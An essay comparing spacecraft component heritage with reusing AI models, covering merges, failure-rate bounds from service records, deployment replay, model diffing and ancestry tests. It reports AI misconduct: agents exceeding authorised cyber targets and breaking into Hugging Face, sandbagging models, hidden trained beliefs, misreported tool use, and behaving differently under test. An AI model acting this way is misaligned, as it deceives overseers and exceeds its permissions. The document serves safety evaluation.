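Engineers often put units from several earlier missions into one spacecraft. As with a merged model, they can't infer from the units' separate records that the whole will work. Barley and colleagues treat a component's physical, thermal and data connections to the rest of the system as part of its heritage. One NASA mission in their study expected to save on thermal design because its instrument resembled one on another spacecraft. When engineers analysed all the instruments together, they found heat problems and had to redesign the arrangement. Lewis and Speece warn that combining inherited units usually requires adapters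 or other workarounds, and insist that a programme still prove that the whole system works.

However, each unit on a spacecraft remains a distinct part after it is installed. Engineers can measure how much heat it gives off, specify the voltage at its connector, and unplug it to test it alone. An averaged model has no distinct group of weights that corresponds to the mathematics parent or the safety parent.

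Even checking which parts of a parent model survive merging can give a misleading picture of what the merged model can do. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (small units that combine information from different parts of a text) that each model needed for its task. Between 49% and 65% of the heads that harm grading depended on were still necessary after merging, yet the merged models could barely grade harm at all.

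Some merges keep larger pieces intact, such as Chimera, which Klagges and colleagues released. DeepSeek's models contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. Chimera takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, from V3-0324. It performed at about R1's level with 40% less output. This is closer to a spacecraft built from inherited units, but nobody had specified how the experts and the router should work together, so the developers had to run the whole model to find out whether they did.

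Model developers, on the other hand, can rebuild a merge with very little effort. If they have kept the parents, they can leave one out or change its share, then repeat every test. They still need to interpret the results carefully when the parents interact. In the two-weight network, removing either parent's change from the merge lowers the output from 4 to 2. Both parents would therefore appear to be at fault, although each had met the limit by itself.

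### What a merge can borrow

The parents' results are most useful when they agree. If all the parents descend from one base model and show the same behaviour, the merge will probably show most of it. Zhou and Rodolà's figures of 83–96% support this for misalignment. Good behaviour may carry over too, but their experiment didn't test that, and even 96% would not be enough for a safeguard that must never fail. If only one parent has been tested for a behaviour, its result is weak evidence about the merge. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only when the others already share the audited behaviour.

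The parents' general abilities are reasonable evidence that the merged model will be capable, particularly if the loss barrier between the parents is low. As after fine-tuning, the developer should test for the parents' known faults both in the subject where each arose and more broadly, because signs of a fault outside that subject may fade first. The developer can reuse the parents' test questions and pass marks unchanged. Merging takes almost no effort, so running these tests will usually be most of the work.

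## What past use proves about a new use

Merging or fine-tuning produces new weights, which need their own tests. If a model's weights haven't changed, its service record still applies, but its developer has to decide how much that record proves about the next customer or product. That depends on whether two premises of the heritage argument hold: that earlier use would have revealed the model's faults, and that the new use is within the old operating envelope.

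### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model has handled $n$ sessions without a failure, and every session fails independently with the same unknown probability $p$. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly reject any value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they keep satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$, so taking logarithms gives

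$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After one million clean sessions, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 3 sessions in a million fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that this confidence means software with a failure probability above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's failure probability is below the bound. Nobody can calculate that without some opinion about the model before the tests.

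A failure rate of three in a million would mean 300 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million sessions a day. The true number may be zero, but the past record isn't enough to rule out 300.

The developer would need 300 million sessions without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. Few engineers could collect that much evidence, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by testing. A service of this size gets that many sessions in three days, but somebody would have to check them for failures.

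### Conditions for the bound

The calculation is valid only under four conditions:

- The item is the same one throughout, including the software around the weights.
- The new use has the same mix of demands as the old one.
- The trials are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely.
- Somebody would have noticed any failure.

A change in the mix can matter a great deal even if every kind of request is familiar. If a share $t_i$ of the requests is of type $i$, and the model fails on a share $q_i$ of those, its overall failure rate is

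$$p = \sum_i t_i\,q_i.$$

A model might never fail on ordinary questions but fail on 1 in 1,000 questions about drug doses. If dose questions make up 1 in 1,000 of all questions, its overall failure rate is 1 in a million, and it has a 37% chance of getting through a million questions without a failure. If a hospital then installs it and half of the questions there are about doses, the failure rate rises to 1 in 2,000, even though the model is exactly as good at each kind of question as before.

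Failures also tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that meets a sudden change in driving conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. They use a model with two numbers, the failure probability $p$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed by another. For small $p$, their formula for the chance of a clean record implies a bound of roughly

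$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-\lambda)\,n}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a million clean sessions count as only 100,000 independent ones, so the bound rises to 30 in a million. If $\lambda$ is 1, the whole record counts as a single test. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites results showing that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference.

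In a chat service, errors may cluster within a conversation, because a model that gets a user's request wrong early on may repeat the mistake in later answers. A developer who counts each message as a separate trial will then overstate how much evidence there is.

Unnoticed failures weaken the bound in a similar way. If people notice only a share $d$ of failures, the bound for a record with no known failures is $3/(dn)$. If $d$ is 1%, a million sessions without a complaint are compatible with up to 300 failures per million, or 30,000 a day for the large service.

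### Reaction wheels and O-rings

A component with a long record of use can still have a fault that takes time to develop, as the early failures of well-proven reaction wheels show. NASA's Kepler telescope, launched in March 2009, carried four wheels and needed three to point accurately. One failed in July 2012 and another in May 2013, which ended Kepler's original search for planets.

A total of operating hours can hide such a fault. If 200 wheels each run for one year without a failure, the record totals 200 wheel-years but contains no evidence about a wheel's fourth year. The failure-free bound assumes that every trial has the same failure probability, which is false for a part that wears out.

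Weights don't wear out, but a developer can still mistake a large total amount of use for evidence about long conversations. A million conversations of ten messages each add up to ten million messages, but none of those conversations reaches a thousandth message.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Hot gas had eroded some of these rings on several flights, but every Shuttle had come back. People took this record as reassurance, though the erosion was a warning. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and Challenger broke up, killing its crew of seven.

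The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, attacked NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring didn't fail until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a safety factor means a part can carry more than its expected load without damage. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers hadn't meant the rings to erode, so Feynman wrote that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred".

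Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The Shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if all 24 flights had been free of trouble, they would only have shown with 95% confidence that the chance of loss was below about 12% per flight. The managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure from the record alone.

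Feynman's objection applies to any record that counts near misses as successes. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, tries to delete the wrong folder and fails because it lacks permission. A developer who counts only actual damage will record that session as clean. But the attempt is evidence that the agent may delete something important once a customer gives it wider permissions.

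### Doubt about a new version

Once the item changes, the old bound no longer applies directly. A developer might still believe the new version is probably as good as the old one.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the new version fails no more than 3 times in a million, and otherwise assumes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The expected rate is at most

$$0.9 \times 0.000003 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000103,$$

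or about 1 in 10,000. For the service with 100 million sessions a day, that is an expected 10,000 failures a day, compared with a bound of 300 before the change. The 10% doubt accounts for 97% of the total. A longer record for the old version would hardly help, because even if it had never failed and never would, the expected rate would still be 1 in 10,000.

Testing the new version helps much more. A version that fails 1 time in 1,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. If the new version passes them all, the developer can practically rule out a failure rate that high, and the expected rate falls back to about 3 in a million.

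That reasoning is a little too simple, because the developer made up the failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A faulty version might fail only 1 time in 10,000, and it would then have a 37% chance of passing the same tests.

### The worst case that fits the evidence

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend and calculate the worst expected failure rate consistent with them.

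Let $p_A$ be the old system's failure probability, which the assessor knows, and $c$ the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is only as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The expected failure probability of the new system is therefore at most

$$c\,p_A + (1 - c).$$

With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $c$ at 90%, the probability of failure is 0.1009, or about one failure in every ten uses. Reducing $p_A$ to 3 in a million barely changes the result.

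Nobody would believe that a serious replacement fails every time, and a few tests are enough to exclude it. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse:

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.513% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
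| 10,000 | 0.100% |

More testing can't bring the figure below 0.1%, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. "No worse" includes "exactly as good", and "at most 1 in 1,000" includes exactly 1 in 1,000. The assessor hasn't claimed that anything better is likely, so in the worst case, anything better has zero probability.

An assessor can get below this floor by justifying a claim that there is some chance the old system has no faults. If that chance is 50% in the same example, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst-case rate to 37 in a million. Such a claim might be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but it's hard to see how anyone could justify it for a large language model, whose developers already know that it makes mistakes. A developer with a long record could instead specify how likely each possible failure rate of the old model is,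 which lowers the floor.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they start from the probabilities assigned to the old system's possible failure rates and update them as the new system is tested. This method looks cautious, but in one of their examples it gives a failure rate of about 9 in a million after 100,000 tests without a failure, while the worst case is 26 in a million. A very unreliable system would have failed the tests, so the worst case is a system just reliable enough to pass them, and the method gives too little weight to that possibility.

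A developer who is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one may do just as well to ignore the old system's record and rely on tests of the new one. In another example with that level of confidence, the worst-case method needs 100,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of 114 in a million. A standard calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,400 to support the same rate with 99% confidence. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an expected rate and the second is a confidence bound.

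The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment. In that case, $c$ is the assessor's confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5's trajectory as a case where this belief was wrong.

### Reasons to think a new version is no worse

An assessor needs good reasons for $c$ because so much depends on it. IEC 61508 avoids the problem by accepting past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao think one could reasonably object that this is too strict. Small changes seldom reduce reliability drastically, so the old record is still relevant, but it is hard to say how much less relevant.

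They describe several changes that could justify high confidence. Engineers might fix a known fault and change nothing else, though fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Engineers might also add an independent monitor that can only make the system safer. Adding an output filter to an unchanged model resembles this second case.

Past use is weaker evidence for a retrained model, because training on one subject can change its behaviour on others. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) points out that engineers can't analyse the effects of retraining in fine detail. So engineers can't limit their doubt to one part of the model, as they could after changing a few lines of code.

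Salako and colleagues also show how a developer can deliberately make a new environment less demanding than the old one. If the tests contain a larger share of difficult requests than real use does, the failure rate should be lower in real use. Within each type, the test requests still have to be typical of what users send, and the developer has to know which types are difficult.

### Replaying old conversations

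AI developers can often run the new model on the tasks the old one handled, which is better than arguing about $c$. Engineers can do the same with flight software by replaying recorded inputs, but they can't fly a new valve on a past mission.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on past conversations. It takes ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next answer. Another model then checks for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and after each release it compared the predicted rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for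 a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). When a kind of behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

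But replay didn't clearly beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, and its average score was no better. This modestly supports the heritage argument, since many rates hardly changed between the two versions. Among the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though, replay was more accurate for eight. The previous model's record is least useful when something has changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

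The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real service. If the software had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since corrected what they think was the main difference.

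The average error also depended on the mix of conversations. It was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Rates of bad behaviour also varied over time while a single model was in release, often by more than they differed between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed the system prompt and other settings during these periods, so changes in what users asked can't explain all of this variation. Even so, a model's record from one month may not predict its behaviour in the next month well.

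According to OpenAI, replay can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that could still occur almost 500 times a day. The main study also left out business customers, developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files, so its results are weaker evidence about those uses.

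### Users, silence and tools

A model's record meets many of the bound's conditions better than a valve's does, though models also have problems that valves don't. Because copies of a model are identical, a developer can pool the experience of millions of users, and replay gives some evidence about a new version before anyone relies on it.

Some users deliberately look for failures. Suppose a wording that makes a model give dangerous instructions appears in 1 of every 10 million sessions. A record of one million sessions has a 90% chance of not containing it. If somebody then posts the wording online and 1 session in 10,000 uses it, a service with 100 million sessions a day has 10,000 failures a day. The model hasn't changed, but the mix of requests has, because people learned what makes it fail. The earlier sessions were a fair sample of use at the time, but no calculation from them could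 have bounded the later failure rate.

Other failures go unseen because nobody reports them. Anthropic investigated the faults in its serving software in 2025 because users complained. A user who believes a false answer doesn't complain, and a user the model has flattered may give it a thumbs-up. A record based on complaints is most complete for annoying failures, such as stray foreign characters, and least complete for harms that users enjoy or can't see. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a long record of clean tests can be weaker evidence than it seems.

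Moving from chat to agent work takes many models outside the range of conditions covered by their past use. A chat model produces text, and a person usually decides what to do with it. An agent edits files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and one task can involve hundreds of these steps. Even if the failure rate per step had the same upper bound as the rate per chat answer, say 3 in a million, a task of 300 steps could fail up to about 1 time in 1,100. But there is little reason to expect the two rates to be the same, because chat use doesn't test whether a model respects limits on what it may do.

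Agents are also harder to replay. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after the imitating model was given the original session, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. If the two sessions were indistinguishable, the expected figure would be 50%. This shows that the simulation looked realistic to a model, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation can predict rare and serious actions, especially when a new agent takes a path the old one never tried.

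In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, according to the testing organisation METR. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but even 300 trials without a violation would leave a true rate of up to 1% plausible. Astra also made unauthorised attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which shows that good behaviour in one test of agents doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

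### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

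In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring setup cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, which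 retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

A developer who compares two models therefore has to use the same harness for both. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a large gain over Sol.

Safety tests can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a model in a harness with poor memory and finds that the model can't complete a dangerous task. The same weights may be able to complete it in a customer's better harness. Although the developer's result would be accurate for the harness it tested, it could be badly wrong for the customer's.

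## Missing specifications and the inspection of weights

A developer can compare a component's old use with its new one only if somebody knows which conditions the component depends on. The heritage argument therefore requires those assumptions to be written down, or at least recoverable. On Ariane 501, a reviewer could have found the unprotected conversion in the code and asked what range of values it assumed. The programmers could have answered, although they had not recorded the range in the code.

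A neural network's assumptions are not written in any line of code, and no programmer chose them. Developers may remember everything they did and still be unable to explain why the model handles one kind of input and fails on another.

NASA's *Subsystem Inheritance Review* (1996) warns that spacecraft designers often lack full information about the decisions behind an inherited item. It recommends a formal review at which engineers compare the item's original requirements with the new project's, line by line. The review does not guarantee success, since JPL used it on Mars Observer, which failed. Engineers also cannot make the comparison without a list of the original requirements.

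### A flight software checklist for an open model

Lewis and Speece provide a checklist of about forty questions for engineers who want to reuse flight software. The table below applies nine of them, slightly reworded, to Olmo 3, a family of language models that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Olmo 3 is a favourable example because Ai2 publishes the training data, training code and many checkpoints as well as the weights.

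| Question | Olmo 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new user analyse and keep the source? | The weights and training code are public | Available |
| Do requirements documents exist for the original role? | Ai2's choice of benchmarks shows what it wanted to improve, but a benchmark doesn't define what the model must always do | Partial |
| Can engineers compare the old and new performance envelopes? | The maximum length of input is known, but not the range of subjects, wordings and tasks that the model handles reliably | Partial |
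| Do design documents exist? | They describe the architecture, but not what particular weights do | Partial |
| Can engineers evaluate the development process? | Ai2 describes the stages of training and publishes the data | Available |
| Are the original test procedures, data and results available? | Ai2 publishes its evaluation code and benchmark scores | Available |
| Is there a current list of known problems? | There are general warnings about false or harmful output, but no full list of faults | Partial |
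| Can engineers evaluate the service history and error rates? | People run their own copies, and nobody collects the failures | Absent |
| Can the original developers advise the new project? | Users can ask questions in public, but Ai2 has no duty to join their reviews | Partial |

The answers give good information about how Ai2 built the model but poor information about what it will do. Lewis and Speece warn against using the checklist as a "tick-a-box" exercise, and the test results show why. They are available, but a hospital would still have to work out whether any of the tests resemble its own use.

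The training data is the best substitute for a missing statement of range. The hospital could search it for medical notes in its own language. If there were hardly any, that would be a clear warning. Finding thousands would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the model had learned to read them correctly.

Developers of open-weight models usually publish much less than Ai2 does, and many keep their training data private. Jiang and colleagues interviewed people who reuse models from Hugging Face and identified three main challenges, two of which were missing information and gaps between claimed and actual performance. A customer who uses a private model over the internet can't answer yes even to the first question on the list.

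### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer who has the weights can at least inspect what happens inside the model. One way is model diffing, which means comparing a model before and after training to find what changed, usually by looking at its internal activity. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, so researchers expect it to make limited changes, which may be easier to understand than the whole network.

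Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version:

1. Take 10,000 passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Run them through both models and record the activity of the middle layer, a list of numbers, at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Subtract the original model's numbers from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages.
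4. Translate the average difference into words that the model associates with it.
5. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers everyday requests, and see how its answers change.

If $h_i$ is the activity on passage $i$ at one of those tokens, the average difference over $N$ passages is

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{tuned}} - h_i^{\text{original}}\right).$$

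Averaging cancels changes that vary between passages and keeps those that fine-tuning made on all of them. For example, if the differences for two passages are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, −0.2), their average is (0.5, 0).

One of the models came from the research on subliminal learning. It was fine-tuned only on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, so a developer who read the training data would have seen only numbers. When the researchers amplified the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about cat coffee.

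Minder and colleagues then gave their results to an AI agent, which tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. It could ask each pair of models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the 33. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details, where the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the agent without them did so for 1%.

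However, researchers had made all 33 models as test cases, mostly by training them on a single narrow subject, and the method depended on that narrow focus. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2, roughly the grade for naming the topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Most developers who reuse a model want to understand that kind of training.

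Averaging can also hide a rare but serious change. Suppose fine-tuning shifts one of the numbers by 10, but only in passages that contain a certain trigger. If one passage in 10,000 contains the trigger, the average shift is 0.001, and a developer would probably overlook it.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed training data. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score. Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' scores at about 30,000 points in ordinary text, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each point, and count how often each token appears in these lists. Fine-tuning may raise the score of "chocolate" almost everywhere without making the model likely to write it, so the method can detect changes that don't show in the model's answers.

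They tried the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 52 false beliefs about how AI training rewards answers. Other researchers had trained the beliefs into the model and then trained it to hide them. The recurring tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes earn more reward if they contain chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief. About a third of the beliefs had a matching token.

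This is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model about its beliefs, but it missed most of them. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of 52 beliefs to match tokens against. A reviewer who saw "chocolate" without that list would know which topic to investigate but not what was wrong. The choice of text also mattered. Tokens for a belief about colour words in Spanish answers emerged when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

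The alternatives aren't reliable either. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### Naming the changes

Other tools try to break a change into features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as an apology. A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models and how strongly each model uses each one. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, fine-tuning may have introduced it.

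The standard crosscoder can show new features where there are none. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Gemma 2 base model from Google with its chat version. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of these labels were unreliable because training pushes the crosscoder to use as few and as small features as possible. It can therefore treat a feature as absent from the base model when that model uses it only weakly. A corrected version gave more reliable results, including features for false information and for several kinds of refusal.

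A crosscoder can also miss real changes that are small and rare, because it learns to reproduce as much of both models' activity as it can, and such changes contribute little to the total. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the crosscoder to reproduce the difference between the models. In 10 test models, including some with emergent misalignment, this method recovered features connected to the fine-tuning. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a plausible label. However, these models again had narrow fine-tuning, and the new crosscoder only matched the simpler averaging method.

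A developer may not need to look inside the model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can describe the differences between two models from their answers about as well as a method based on internal features. This is useful to customers of private models, who see only the answers. But comparing answers can't reveal a behaviour that the chosen questions don't bring out.

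### Using a parent's tools on its descendants

Tools that break a model's activity into features take a lot of computing to build. If tools built for a base model still worked on models derived from it, reusing them would save computing.

Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, which do for one model what a crosscoder does for two. Researchers test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A perfect reconstruction would not change the predictions.

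*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports such a test on Gemma 2. An autoencoder trained on the base model raised the loss by 0.8631 on that model and by 0.8860 on the chat version, less than 3% more. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public set of autoencoders, found that those trained on the base version of a larger model worked almost as well on its chat version as ones trained on the chat version itself.

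How well an autoencoder transfers between models can depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest.

Prediction loss is an imperfect measure of whether a tool still works. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that an autoencoder trained on the base model raised the loss by 0.162 on that model and by only 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the autoencoder suits the instruction-tuned model better, because the tasks used to test that model may be less sensitive to the autoencoder's errors.

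A more serious problem is that a new behaviour may hardly affect the average loss. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. If so, an old autoencoder could score well but lack a feature for the behaviour a developer most needs to find. The old autoencoder would be more useful for checking whether features linked to the parent's known faults are still active.

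Developers can also update an old tool gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a method that retrains the autoencoder first on the base model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Changing the data and the model separately helps show which features come from the fine-tuning itself.

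### Open weights and sealed boxes

Even with these limits, a developer who has the weights can examine a model much more freely than an engineer can examine a flight unit. The programmes with tin-coated capacitors learned about the coating only because somebody took a transmitter apart. A model's developer can record the activity of any layer, or change a weight to see what happens and then restore it exactly.

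Flight documents can also be badly wrong. Another programme in Lewis and Speece's collection planned to reuse some interface electronics boards for a very similar purpose. Its engineers judged from the specification that the boards were "plug and play" and allowed few engineering hours for the work. They later discovered that the inherited designs were full of marked-up changes and unusable, and the redesign caused severe delays and extra costs. Weights can't differ from their drawings in this way, because the weights file is itself the component being reused.

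Engineers have a big advantage over model developers because they know what the parts are for. An engineer who finds a cracked cable in a transmitter can tell that it is a fault and roughly what it will do. A developer can read every weight in a model and still not recognise a fault. Access to the weights therefore makes up for only part of the missing specification, and customers of private models lack that access.

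### Seven missions and one fix

A developer also needs to know where a component came from, because somebody may already have found a fault in one of its relatives. The flight software with the stalled-task fault passed through three generations of spacecraft. The original programme fixed its own copy without telling two second-generation missions, and the others got a fix in different ways:

- One second-generation mission took its copy later, so it received the fix with the software. Third-generation missions that copied from it were also protected.
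- Other third-generation missions copied from the missions without the fix. They heard about the problem informally and wrote their own versions of the fix.

The two missions that flew without the fix had the same original software as the others. They copied it too early, if that was a mistake, and then heard nothing more. The informal warnings helped, but they left several different fixes in use. An engineer who later found a flaw in one fix would have had to work out which missions used it.

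Software projects that rely on ready-made AI models could easily have the same trouble. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared how open-source projects manage their models and their code libraries:

| | Models | Code libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in which something changed | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Changes that added something | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Changes that removed something | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Changes that updated a version | No such category | 38.9% |
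| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| Changes for which they gave a reason | 23.0% | 14.3% |

The last two figures for libraries come from a sample of 420 changes. Library fixes usually arrive as new versions, and version updates were the most common library change. Models have no comparable routine, and only 3.1% of model changes replaced one model with another. If a developer fixes a fault in a successor model, few of these projects will get the fix soon, though keeping an old model isn't negligent in itself.

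Developers documented only 16.8% of the cases in which they removed a model, so later developers may not know that someone already tried the model and dropped it. But they gave reasons for changes to models more often than for changes to libraries. Some projects added a second model to test the one they already had.

### Ancestry tests

Hugging Face has a field for recording a model's parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. More than 60% of the models on the site document no parent.

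The weights can supply part of the missing record. Networks trained from different random starting points end up with largely unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Researchers can therefore look for shared ancestry even if somebody has renamed the model or changed how it behaves. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in the attention part of each layer, and compares models by how that spread changes from layer to layer.

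Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also tried to separate true descendants from distilled models, which may only behave like them. Their score separated the two groups perfectly in tests on small networks and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated to it. Ten models is a small sample, but other methods have worked on larger ones. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models and distinguished independent models from relatives, and some close relatives from one another.

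Finding no shared ancestry doesn't rule out an inherited fault, because a distilled model can acquire traits from a teacher with different weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs, so it can be used when the models share no weights. It needs only 250 runs of each model, but its results are leads to investigate rather than proof of descent.

For merges, one can often recover the proportions as well as the parents. Suppose three weights are (2, 5, 1) in one parent, (4, 1, 3) in the other and (2.5, 4, 1.5) in the merge. Only a share of 75% for the first parent fits all three. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool finds the shares that best fit a sample of weights, for which it downloads 100–300 MB of a 15 GB model. The method works because the common ways of merging are nearly linear. However, the tool can identify a parent only if its database contains that parent or a close relative.

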